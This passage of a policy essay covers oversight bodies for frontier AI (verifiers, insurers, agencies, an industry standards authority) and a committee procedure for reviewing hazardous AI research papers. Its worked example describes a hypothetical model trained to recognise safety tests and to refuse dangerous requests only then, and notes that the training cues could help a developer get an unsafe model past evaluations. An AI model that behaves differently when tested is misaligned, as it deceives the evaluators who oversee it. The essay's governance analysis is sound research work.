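| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

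The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. A verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk of an incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a verifier thought such an incident was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for an initial 45 days and, after a formal finding, for 90 days at a time.

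Supporters argue that private verifiers would know more about AI than legislators do and that competition would keep their standards current. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from a legal research institute, presents this argument and the objection that the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, confirms that each company would retain a verifier "of its choice", though Commerce would set rules on independence. For the separate yearly audit, the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would ban financial ties between auditor and developer and forbid pay that depends on the result, but the auditor would still have an incentive to win the next year's contract.

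The sponsors seem aware of the problem, since the bill would have government auditors report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. They could fix more of it by letting Commerce assign a verifier to each company. The companies would still pay the verifiers but could no longer choose their own. Assignment is more important when the standard is as loose as "benefits outweigh risks", because two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether it had been met.

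States have tried weaker versions. According to LawAI, Connecticut has authorized a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that would have shielded companies from lawsuits failed this year.

### Insurers with money at risk

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. Because an insurer has to pay for the damage if it misjudges a model, while a verifier would keep its fee, the insurer has a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless companies more, as the utilities' own insurer does using INPO's grades. In another essay, LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house isn't rewarded for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that protection. An insurer covering several AI companies might pay for safety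 research that no single company would fund.

Insurers know little about AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites reports that some insurers, including AIG, have asked for permission to limit what they pay out for AI's mistakes.

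Insurance also works worst for the largest disasters. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year, so it will demand about a hundredth of the caution that the full risk warrants. Insurers may be good at pricing the risk of a faulty chatbot or a small data breach, but someone else would have to watch for catastrophes.

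### A government agency

A federal agency could legally require companies to hand over a model and would not need their fees. Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*). An agency would also answer, through elected officials, to people who have no seat on an industry board but might be hurt by a bad model.

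The strongest objection to an agency is that it may lack the skill to use its powers. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests frontier models, but some people involved in planning the companies' own body doubt the centre has the resources to keep up, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. An agency is also vulnerable to changes of government, as virologists learned when their 2024 review policy never took effect.

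### Separating the money

Nguyen and colleagues would not leave all the work to any one of these bodies. They want to divide the job of a standards body into parts and pay for each differently:

- Neutral money alone would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". No AI company could contribute.
- Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
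- Organizations with a record of public service would do the evaluations. One suggestion is to pair the RAND research institute, which has experience of secret work, with a civil liberties group.
- Companies would promise money for several years and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in the same contract, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

The last idea is the most useful because it addresses the weakness of METR's position. An evaluator with a guaranteed budget but no guaranteed access can still lose that access after a harsh report. But a contract eventually expires, and the company may then refuse to renew both the funding and the access.

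Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source of neutral funding. Congress could provide money, but legislators can threaten a budget as easily as a company can. Foundations could also contribute, but their priorities change. A compulsory fee like the accounting board's would be steadier, but it would still be industry money, so Nguyen and colleagues' rule would seem to exclude it.

The proposal also addresses a problem FINRA never had, since testing a frontier model can produce findings that are themselves valuable to a foreign government. It would publish general ratings, give the detailed results to the company, and classify findings about the most dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, but outsiders would often be unable to check the reasons for the most serious rulings.

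### From the White House plan to the task force

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal. The White House drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it and it stalled. 李 reports that officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

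By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body modelled on FINRA that would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce them. The SEC oversees FINRA, but without a similar overseer the new body would be a trade association with its own rules. A company could ignore a ruling it disliked, and nobody outside could overrule a lenient one.

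The working group has discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Barnes would bring expertise, but METR would then find it harder to persuade sceptics that it was independent of the companies it reviews.

In September, President Trump said that the government would watch AI closely "through the Department of Justice", which sounded like a threat, but later that month he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, and the accord encouraged them to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump has called it "morally binding", so it presumably isn't legally binding.

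In early October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups he said it would consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Academic researchers are not on the list. Clayton used to chair the SEC, where he oversaw FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that he will give the companies implicit permission to regulate themselves.

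The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks and warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, but did not discuss new laws or rules. As of early December, the task force does not appear to have decided anything about a standards body, and the companies do not appear to have launched theirs. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill had not moved beyond its referral to committees by early September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

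### What researchers would get

Most of these bodies would barely affect academics. Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, and gives startups and academia as examples. The FRONTIER Act's lowest threshold, 10²⁶ operations, has much the same effect. A university with 100 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 79 years to reach it. Those academics would face no delay, but they would have no vote unless the board's independent experts came from universities. Nguyen and colleagues' plan offers academics more, because it would pay outside evaluators and guarantee them access to models that few academics see. A government agency might affect academics most, since it could attach conditions to their grants, as NIH did.

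Open-source developers have more reason to worry. Hassabis proposes testing frontier-class models whether or not their developers release the weights. There is a good argument for this, since released weights can't be recalled. But that also makes failing the test a bigger setback for an open developer, who can't release the model now and fix it later. Insurance would be even harder on open developers, because they earn little from a free model to pay a premium, and neither they nor the insurer can see how others use it.

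According to 李, the companies' body would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of evaluations, but could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body would become a barrier to competitors and give open-source developers little part in setting the standards. The developers left out at first would accept an unwelcome result more readily if they had helped to write the test. A board seat would help only if they chose who filled it, whereas Google itself chose the conservative member of its 2019 council.

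Staff at the large laboratories do much of the hazardous work before any release, so they would see little of Hassabis's examiners. The FRONTIER Act goes further because it covers models that a company uses only internally. Its yearly auditors could question employees and inspect systems, though the company could stop them from taking notes or copies. The bill would also create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report serious incidents to the government. An engineer might use it if she were sure that her employer would not find out. But if every near miss that staff disclosed raised the company's insurance premium, managers would have a reason to discourage disclosure.

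Who leads the body matters to all three groups. The AI researchers surveyed in 2019 distrusted national militaries, so a body that takes direction from an intelligence chief would probably find it harder to earn researchers' trust.

### If the body reviewed research

Examiners can use benchmark scores to decide which models to review, but not to identify dangerous papers. The first demonstration of a cheap way to remove safety training might use a small model that falls far below any threshold. To catch such work, the standards body would have to drop the exemption for academia. It would then oversee thousands of people instead of a handful of companies, and most of those people would have had no part in setting it up. One remedy, similar to FINRA's reserved seats for small firms, would be to let academics and independent developers elect their own governors.

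Company funding would also become a bigger problem. Some of the most valuable hazardous research shows that a particular company's safeguards fail. If that company paid a third of the reviewers' budget, the researchers would have good reason to suspect any advice to withhold their findings, even when the advice was right.

Disputes over research reviews would also be harder to settle than disputes over tests. A company that thinks a test result is wrong can ask the examiners to run the test again, but an author who thinks a reviewer has exaggerated what criminals could do with a method can't settle the matter with an experiment that would be safe to run.

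The reviewers would probably also have less legal power. Congress can require a product to pass a safety test before it is sold, but an order not to publish a paper restricts speech and would face the same constitutional objection as the controls on cryptographers' papers. A body that reviewed AI papers would probably have to rely on authors to comply voluntarily.

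## How a committee for hazardous AI papers could work

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out the most specific procedure so far for deciding what AI researchers should hold back. It is part of a longer code of practice for research on AI safety, and it works like this:

1. Researchers who want to withhold something form a committee of the lead investigator, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study, and at least one outside expert on the subject.
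2. The committee completes and signs a form with five parts: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm is, what precautions could reduce it, how much to release, and when to reconsider.
3. It adds an entry to a public log, with the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the names of the members who signed.
4. Others can challenge the restriction or the choice of members. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must be new.

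The committee can make everything public, remove dangerous details, give access only to vetted outsiders, or delay release. If somebody will use the research to justify deploying a model, Navaie wants a standing body to decide and to keep minutes.

### Weak points in the procedure

Navaie's main concern is that researchers will use information hazards as an excuse for secrecy, so the procedure starts only when researchers want to withhold something. A team that sees no danger in its paper can publish everything without forming a committee, and outsiders can challenge a restriction but not a release. The procedure could embarrass a company that hides awkward results, but it would miss most of the papers that a review body exists to catch. To catch those papers, somebody other than the author has to be able to start a review.

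Giving the investigator a seat on the committee is another problem, because investigators know the work best but also gain from publishing quickly or keeping a valuable dataset from rivals. Navaie doesn't say who chooses the other members or how the committee votes. If the investigator picks both colleagues and the majority decides, the investigator needs only one friendly colleague to control the decision. The investigator could also sit on the second committee, because two new members out of three satisfy the rule. The Health Effects Institute had a better arrangement in 1998, when the original investigators could comment on the reanalysis but not take part in it.

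Most of these committees would also dissolve after one decision. Their members have reputations to protect, but the committees themselves would never build a record that a nervous author could consult.

The procedure also has no penalty for ignoring it. Navaie accepts that a laboratory adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, and relies on conferences, funders and regulators to require it. Random audits would catch some people who only appear to comply. Nobody appears to have tried the committee procedure yet. Navaie tested a scoring system for the wider code on eight papers, but that is little evidence of how a committee of three would handle a dangerous paper.

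### Who could host the committee

The choice of host largely determines who has to submit.

| Host | Who would have to submit | Who could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funder | Researchers with its grants | Companies and others who pay for their own work |
| Conference | Authors who want a place in its programme | Authors content with a preprint or another venue |
| Preprint server | Authors who want to post there | Anyone with a website |
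| Company ethics board | The company's staff | Everyone else |
| Government institute | Nobody, unless a law requires it | Researchers abroad, and small projects that officials cannot find |
| Independent non-profit | Nobody, unless a funder or conference requires it | Anyone not bound by such a requirement |

A funder can act early and has money to withhold, as Stanford's panel showed. But its own rules can conflict with a committee's decisions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, describes a team that discovers a danger halfway through a project whose grant requires it to publish everything. A funder that hosts a committee would have to let grantees follow the committee's decisions.

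Conferences can offer publication, which even rich companies want. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a confidential panel of five to seven people, serving three-year terms, to examine evidence too sensitive to publish. It estimates 40 to 60 hours of work per paper and suggests starting with at most five papers per conference cycle. The panel would check claims that a model is safe rather than screen for hazards, but a hazard committee would need much the same structure. The panel's main weakness as a template for such a committee is timing, because many AI authors post a preprint before a conference has judged the paper.

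A preprint server could close that gap. arXiv, the main one for AI, already penalises authors who leave unchecked AI errors, such as invented references, in their papers, according to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). But judging a hazard is much harder than checking a reference, and a server's moderators have little time for each paper.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considers the options for a company. An internal board knows more about the company's work, but managers can disband it. A contract can make an external board's rulings binding, but a company that breaks the contract risks only a legal claim. The paper suggests letting the board choose its own later members and, as at Meta's Oversight Board, protecting its funding and its members' seats from a company that dislikes a ruling. Members of a board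 without such powers can still resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations made the disagreement public but left the company without these critics.

Only a government could compel everybody in a country to submit their work for review. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses compulsory review of research plans and results under a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. Even then, officials would struggle to find small projects. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models took the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop. He also warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research.

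Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, who advise on difficult publication decisions. An independent non-profit could run this pool for several funders, conferences and companies at once. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board with several clients gains experience faster, and that no single client would pay for all of it. The funders and conferences would impose penalties, which the non-profit could not do itself. This combination looks best for academic papers, though it would cover company research only when a company wanted to publish.

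### One paper from submission to ruling

Suppose a university group trains a small language model to deceive its testers. The model refuses dangerous requests when it recognises a safety test and answers them otherwise. The group also built a detector that catches the deception in eight cases out of ten. It wants to publish the paper, the 20,000 conversations it used for training, and the model's weights. A non-profit runs the committee, and both the group's funder and its chosen conference require the committee to rule before the group publishes any of this.

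#### Intake and priority

Authors state on the submission form whether they trained or tested a model for deception, hacking, self-replication or help with weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues use a similar trigger for review, because authors can report what they did more reliably than they can judge whether it is dangerous. Current checklists require authors to judge the danger. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which releases AI models that assist with peer review, answers "N/A" to a question about safeguards because the models have "no high-risk dual-use potential". That is probably correct, but a team with a dangerous model could give the same answer in good faith.

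In January, the deception group ticks a box and uploads its paper. The same day, the committee publishes the file's hash, or fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the contents. If a rival announces the same discovery in March, the group can later release its file, and anyone can confirm that it matches the January fingerprint. This answers Partnership on AI's complaint that researchers cannot register a finding without publishing it. Breit promised physicists their original dates, but they had to trust him to keep the promise. A fingerprint won't earn citations, so the committee should also write confidential letters for authors applying for jobs.

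#### Conflicts and reviewers

Staff check the committee's pool of reviewers for conflicts in the first two days. They exclude anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years or recently had a funding relationship with the authors' university, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. They also need to exclude rivals who are building a similar detector. People who write the safety tests that the model fooled know best how much damage publication would do, but the paper embarrasses them, so they give evidence without voting.

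The committee's chair then picks three reviewers from a pool: a researcher who has trained deceptive models, a security specialist who can judge what an attacker would do with the material, and a scientist from outside AI safety. Researchers in the field elected half of the pool. The authors can reject one reviewer without giving a reason. They answer the reviewers' questions but don't vote.

#### Deadline and ruling

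The reviewers have 14 days and can take another 14 if they explain why. After that, the authors may publish. Researchers have no such right under the 90-day target of the 2026 biology review body. With automatic release, an understaffed committee would let hazardous papers through, so the funders must pay for enough reviewers.

The person most likely to misuse the work is a developer who wants an unsafe model to pass a safety test. The training conversations contain the cues the model uses to recognise a test, and the developer could use them to train a much larger model. The small model is too weak to do much harm itself, but Partnership on AI warns that an organisation may publish the parts it thinks are safe and a student may then reconstruct the rest. The committee therefore pays an engineer to spend two days trying to recover the cues. She fails with the edited paper alone but succeeds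 when she also has the weights.

| Item | Ruling | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | Publish now without the list of cues | Other researchers can learn how the detector works |
| Conversations | Vetted researchers only | They would help train a larger deceptive model |
| Weights | Vetted researchers only, reconsider in six months | Anyone could use them to recover the cues |

The committee could also have released everything, delayed everything or advised against publishing any of it. Instead, it uses the six months to warn the organisations that write the tests, so that they can remove the cues. Computer security researchers routinely warn a software maker before they publish a flaw. Partnership on AI notes that such a warning is often impossible in AI because nobody is responsible for fixing the problem, but in this case the organisations that write the tests are responsible.

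#### Appeal and public record

The authors object that other laboratories cannot check their detector without the weights. They have seven days to appeal, and three new reviewers have 14 days to decide. The new panel keeps the restriction but orders the committee to grant access to two university teams that want to repeat the experiment. The whole process has taken 35 days. Unlike Navaie's procedure, this one also lets a reviewer who thinks a ruling is too lenient send it to a second panel before release.

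The public log lists the ruling, the vote, the date for reconsidering and the three reviewers' names. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have panel members sign by role instead. Anonymity protects reviewers from pressure, but the P3CO group found that authors trust unnamed reviewers less. The log should describe the withheld material only as "training data and weights". The committee should post entries in quarterly batches, because attentive readers can work out whose paper an entry concerns if it appears just after a well-known group submits one. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) also recommends publishing statistics on papers rejected for risk, by subfield and institution. These would show whether the committee was stricter with small universities than with famous laboratories.

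If the group posts the weights anyway, the conference can reject its paper and the funder can stop the next payment, but neither can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### How many papers the committee would see

The deception group admitted what it had done. To catch groups that don't, the committee would have to screen every paper. Suppose that 1 paper in 1,000 is hazardous, and that an automatic screen flags 90% of hazardous papers and 5% of harmless ones. The share of flagged papers that are hazardous is then

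(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%.

The screen is 18 times as likely to flag a hazardous paper as a harmless one. But hazardous papers are so rare that more than 98% of the authors whose papers it flagged would have done nothing dangerous.

Suppose also that a large preprint server asks the committee to screen 42,000 papers in a month. At the rates above, about 42 papers would be hazardous. The screen would flag 38 of them, along with about 2,100 harmless ones. At 40 to 60 hours per paper, reviewing all the flagged papers would take roughly 530 to 800 people working full time.

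A quick second check before full panel review makes this manageable. If a specialist spends half an hour on each flagged paper, seven people can do the work. If the specialists are as accurate as the screen and make different mistakes, they would send 34 hazardous papers and about 105 harmless ones to full panels, so nearly a quarter of the papers the panels review would be hazardous. The panels would need 35 to 52 full-time reviewers. The two checks together would miss 8 of the 42 hazardous papers, and probably more in practice, because both are likely to miss blandly written papers.

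Screening fewer subjects would also help. If 1 in 20 papers on automated hacking is hazardous, almost half of those the same screen flagged would be hazardous. Jimenez and colleagues argue that AI-written manuscripts are already arriving faster than people can review them, so a committee that tried to read everything would fall further behind each year.

### Objections and replies

#### Censorship

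Authors may call any of this censorship. Unlike a government ban, a conference's rejection leaves the author free to publish elsewhere, but that freedom shrinks if every large conference and funder relies on the same committee. The committee's rulings should therefore expire unless it renews them. It should also have to justify each restriction, as Navaie proposes, and authors should never have to prove that their work is safe. A committee that restricts a tenth of the papers its panels see will be easier to defend than one that restricts most of them.

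#### Delay

Delay harms people who have done nothing wrong. In the preprint server example, the specialists' check would clear about 2,000 harmless papers, and most of those authors might wait only two days. The other 105 could wait two weeks or more. Partnership on AI describes a worse case, in which an organisation delays a system to make it safer and a competitor releases a similar one first. A fingerprint protects the delayed organisation's claim to the discovery but not its market. The committee can reduce the harm by lifting a restriction as soon as someone else publishes the same material.

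#### Leaks

A committee that collects the field's most dangerous papers is an obvious target for spies. If five people read each of a month's 34 hazardous papers, and each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking any one of them, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰, or about 16%. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose banning local copies, logging all access, and dividing the work among several secure institutions. If the authors were going to publish a paper anyway, a leak leaves the world no worse off than having no committee. A leak does more harm when authors would otherwise have kept a result to themselves, so the committee should let them ask for advice without handing over the full method.

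#### Advantage to large companies

Large companies can afford lawyers and staff to deal with a committee, while a doctoral student has to fill in the forms alone. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, write that restricting publication can concentrate power in a few rich groups and countries. The committee could pay staff to help small groups prepare submissions, and should give academics the same access to restricted material as company researchers.

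Companies can also present commercial secrecy as caution. When OpenAI delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, one critic suggested the delay might be a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established institutions could make such decisions more legitimate. An outside committee would have given the critics a ruling from people who did not work for OpenAI. Navaie's emphasis on justifying secrecy is most useful here, although he would let a company's own safety team replace the outside expert in some cases involving proprietary knowledge.

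#### Publication elsewhere

Authors who dislike the committee can post their work on a website, and another group may publish the same result anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that even a short delay can help if defenders use the time, as the test makers did in the invented case. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies submit their best work to conferences because peer review gives the work credibility that a company report lacks. That argument is stronger for a young academic than for a company whose results already make the news. Partnership on AI also worries that talented young researchers will choose employers that don't review for risk, because publishing freely helps their careers. A committee can do little about someone determined to publish, but most researchers want their colleagues' approval. Hiring panels could help by giving credit for work that an author agreed to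 withhold.
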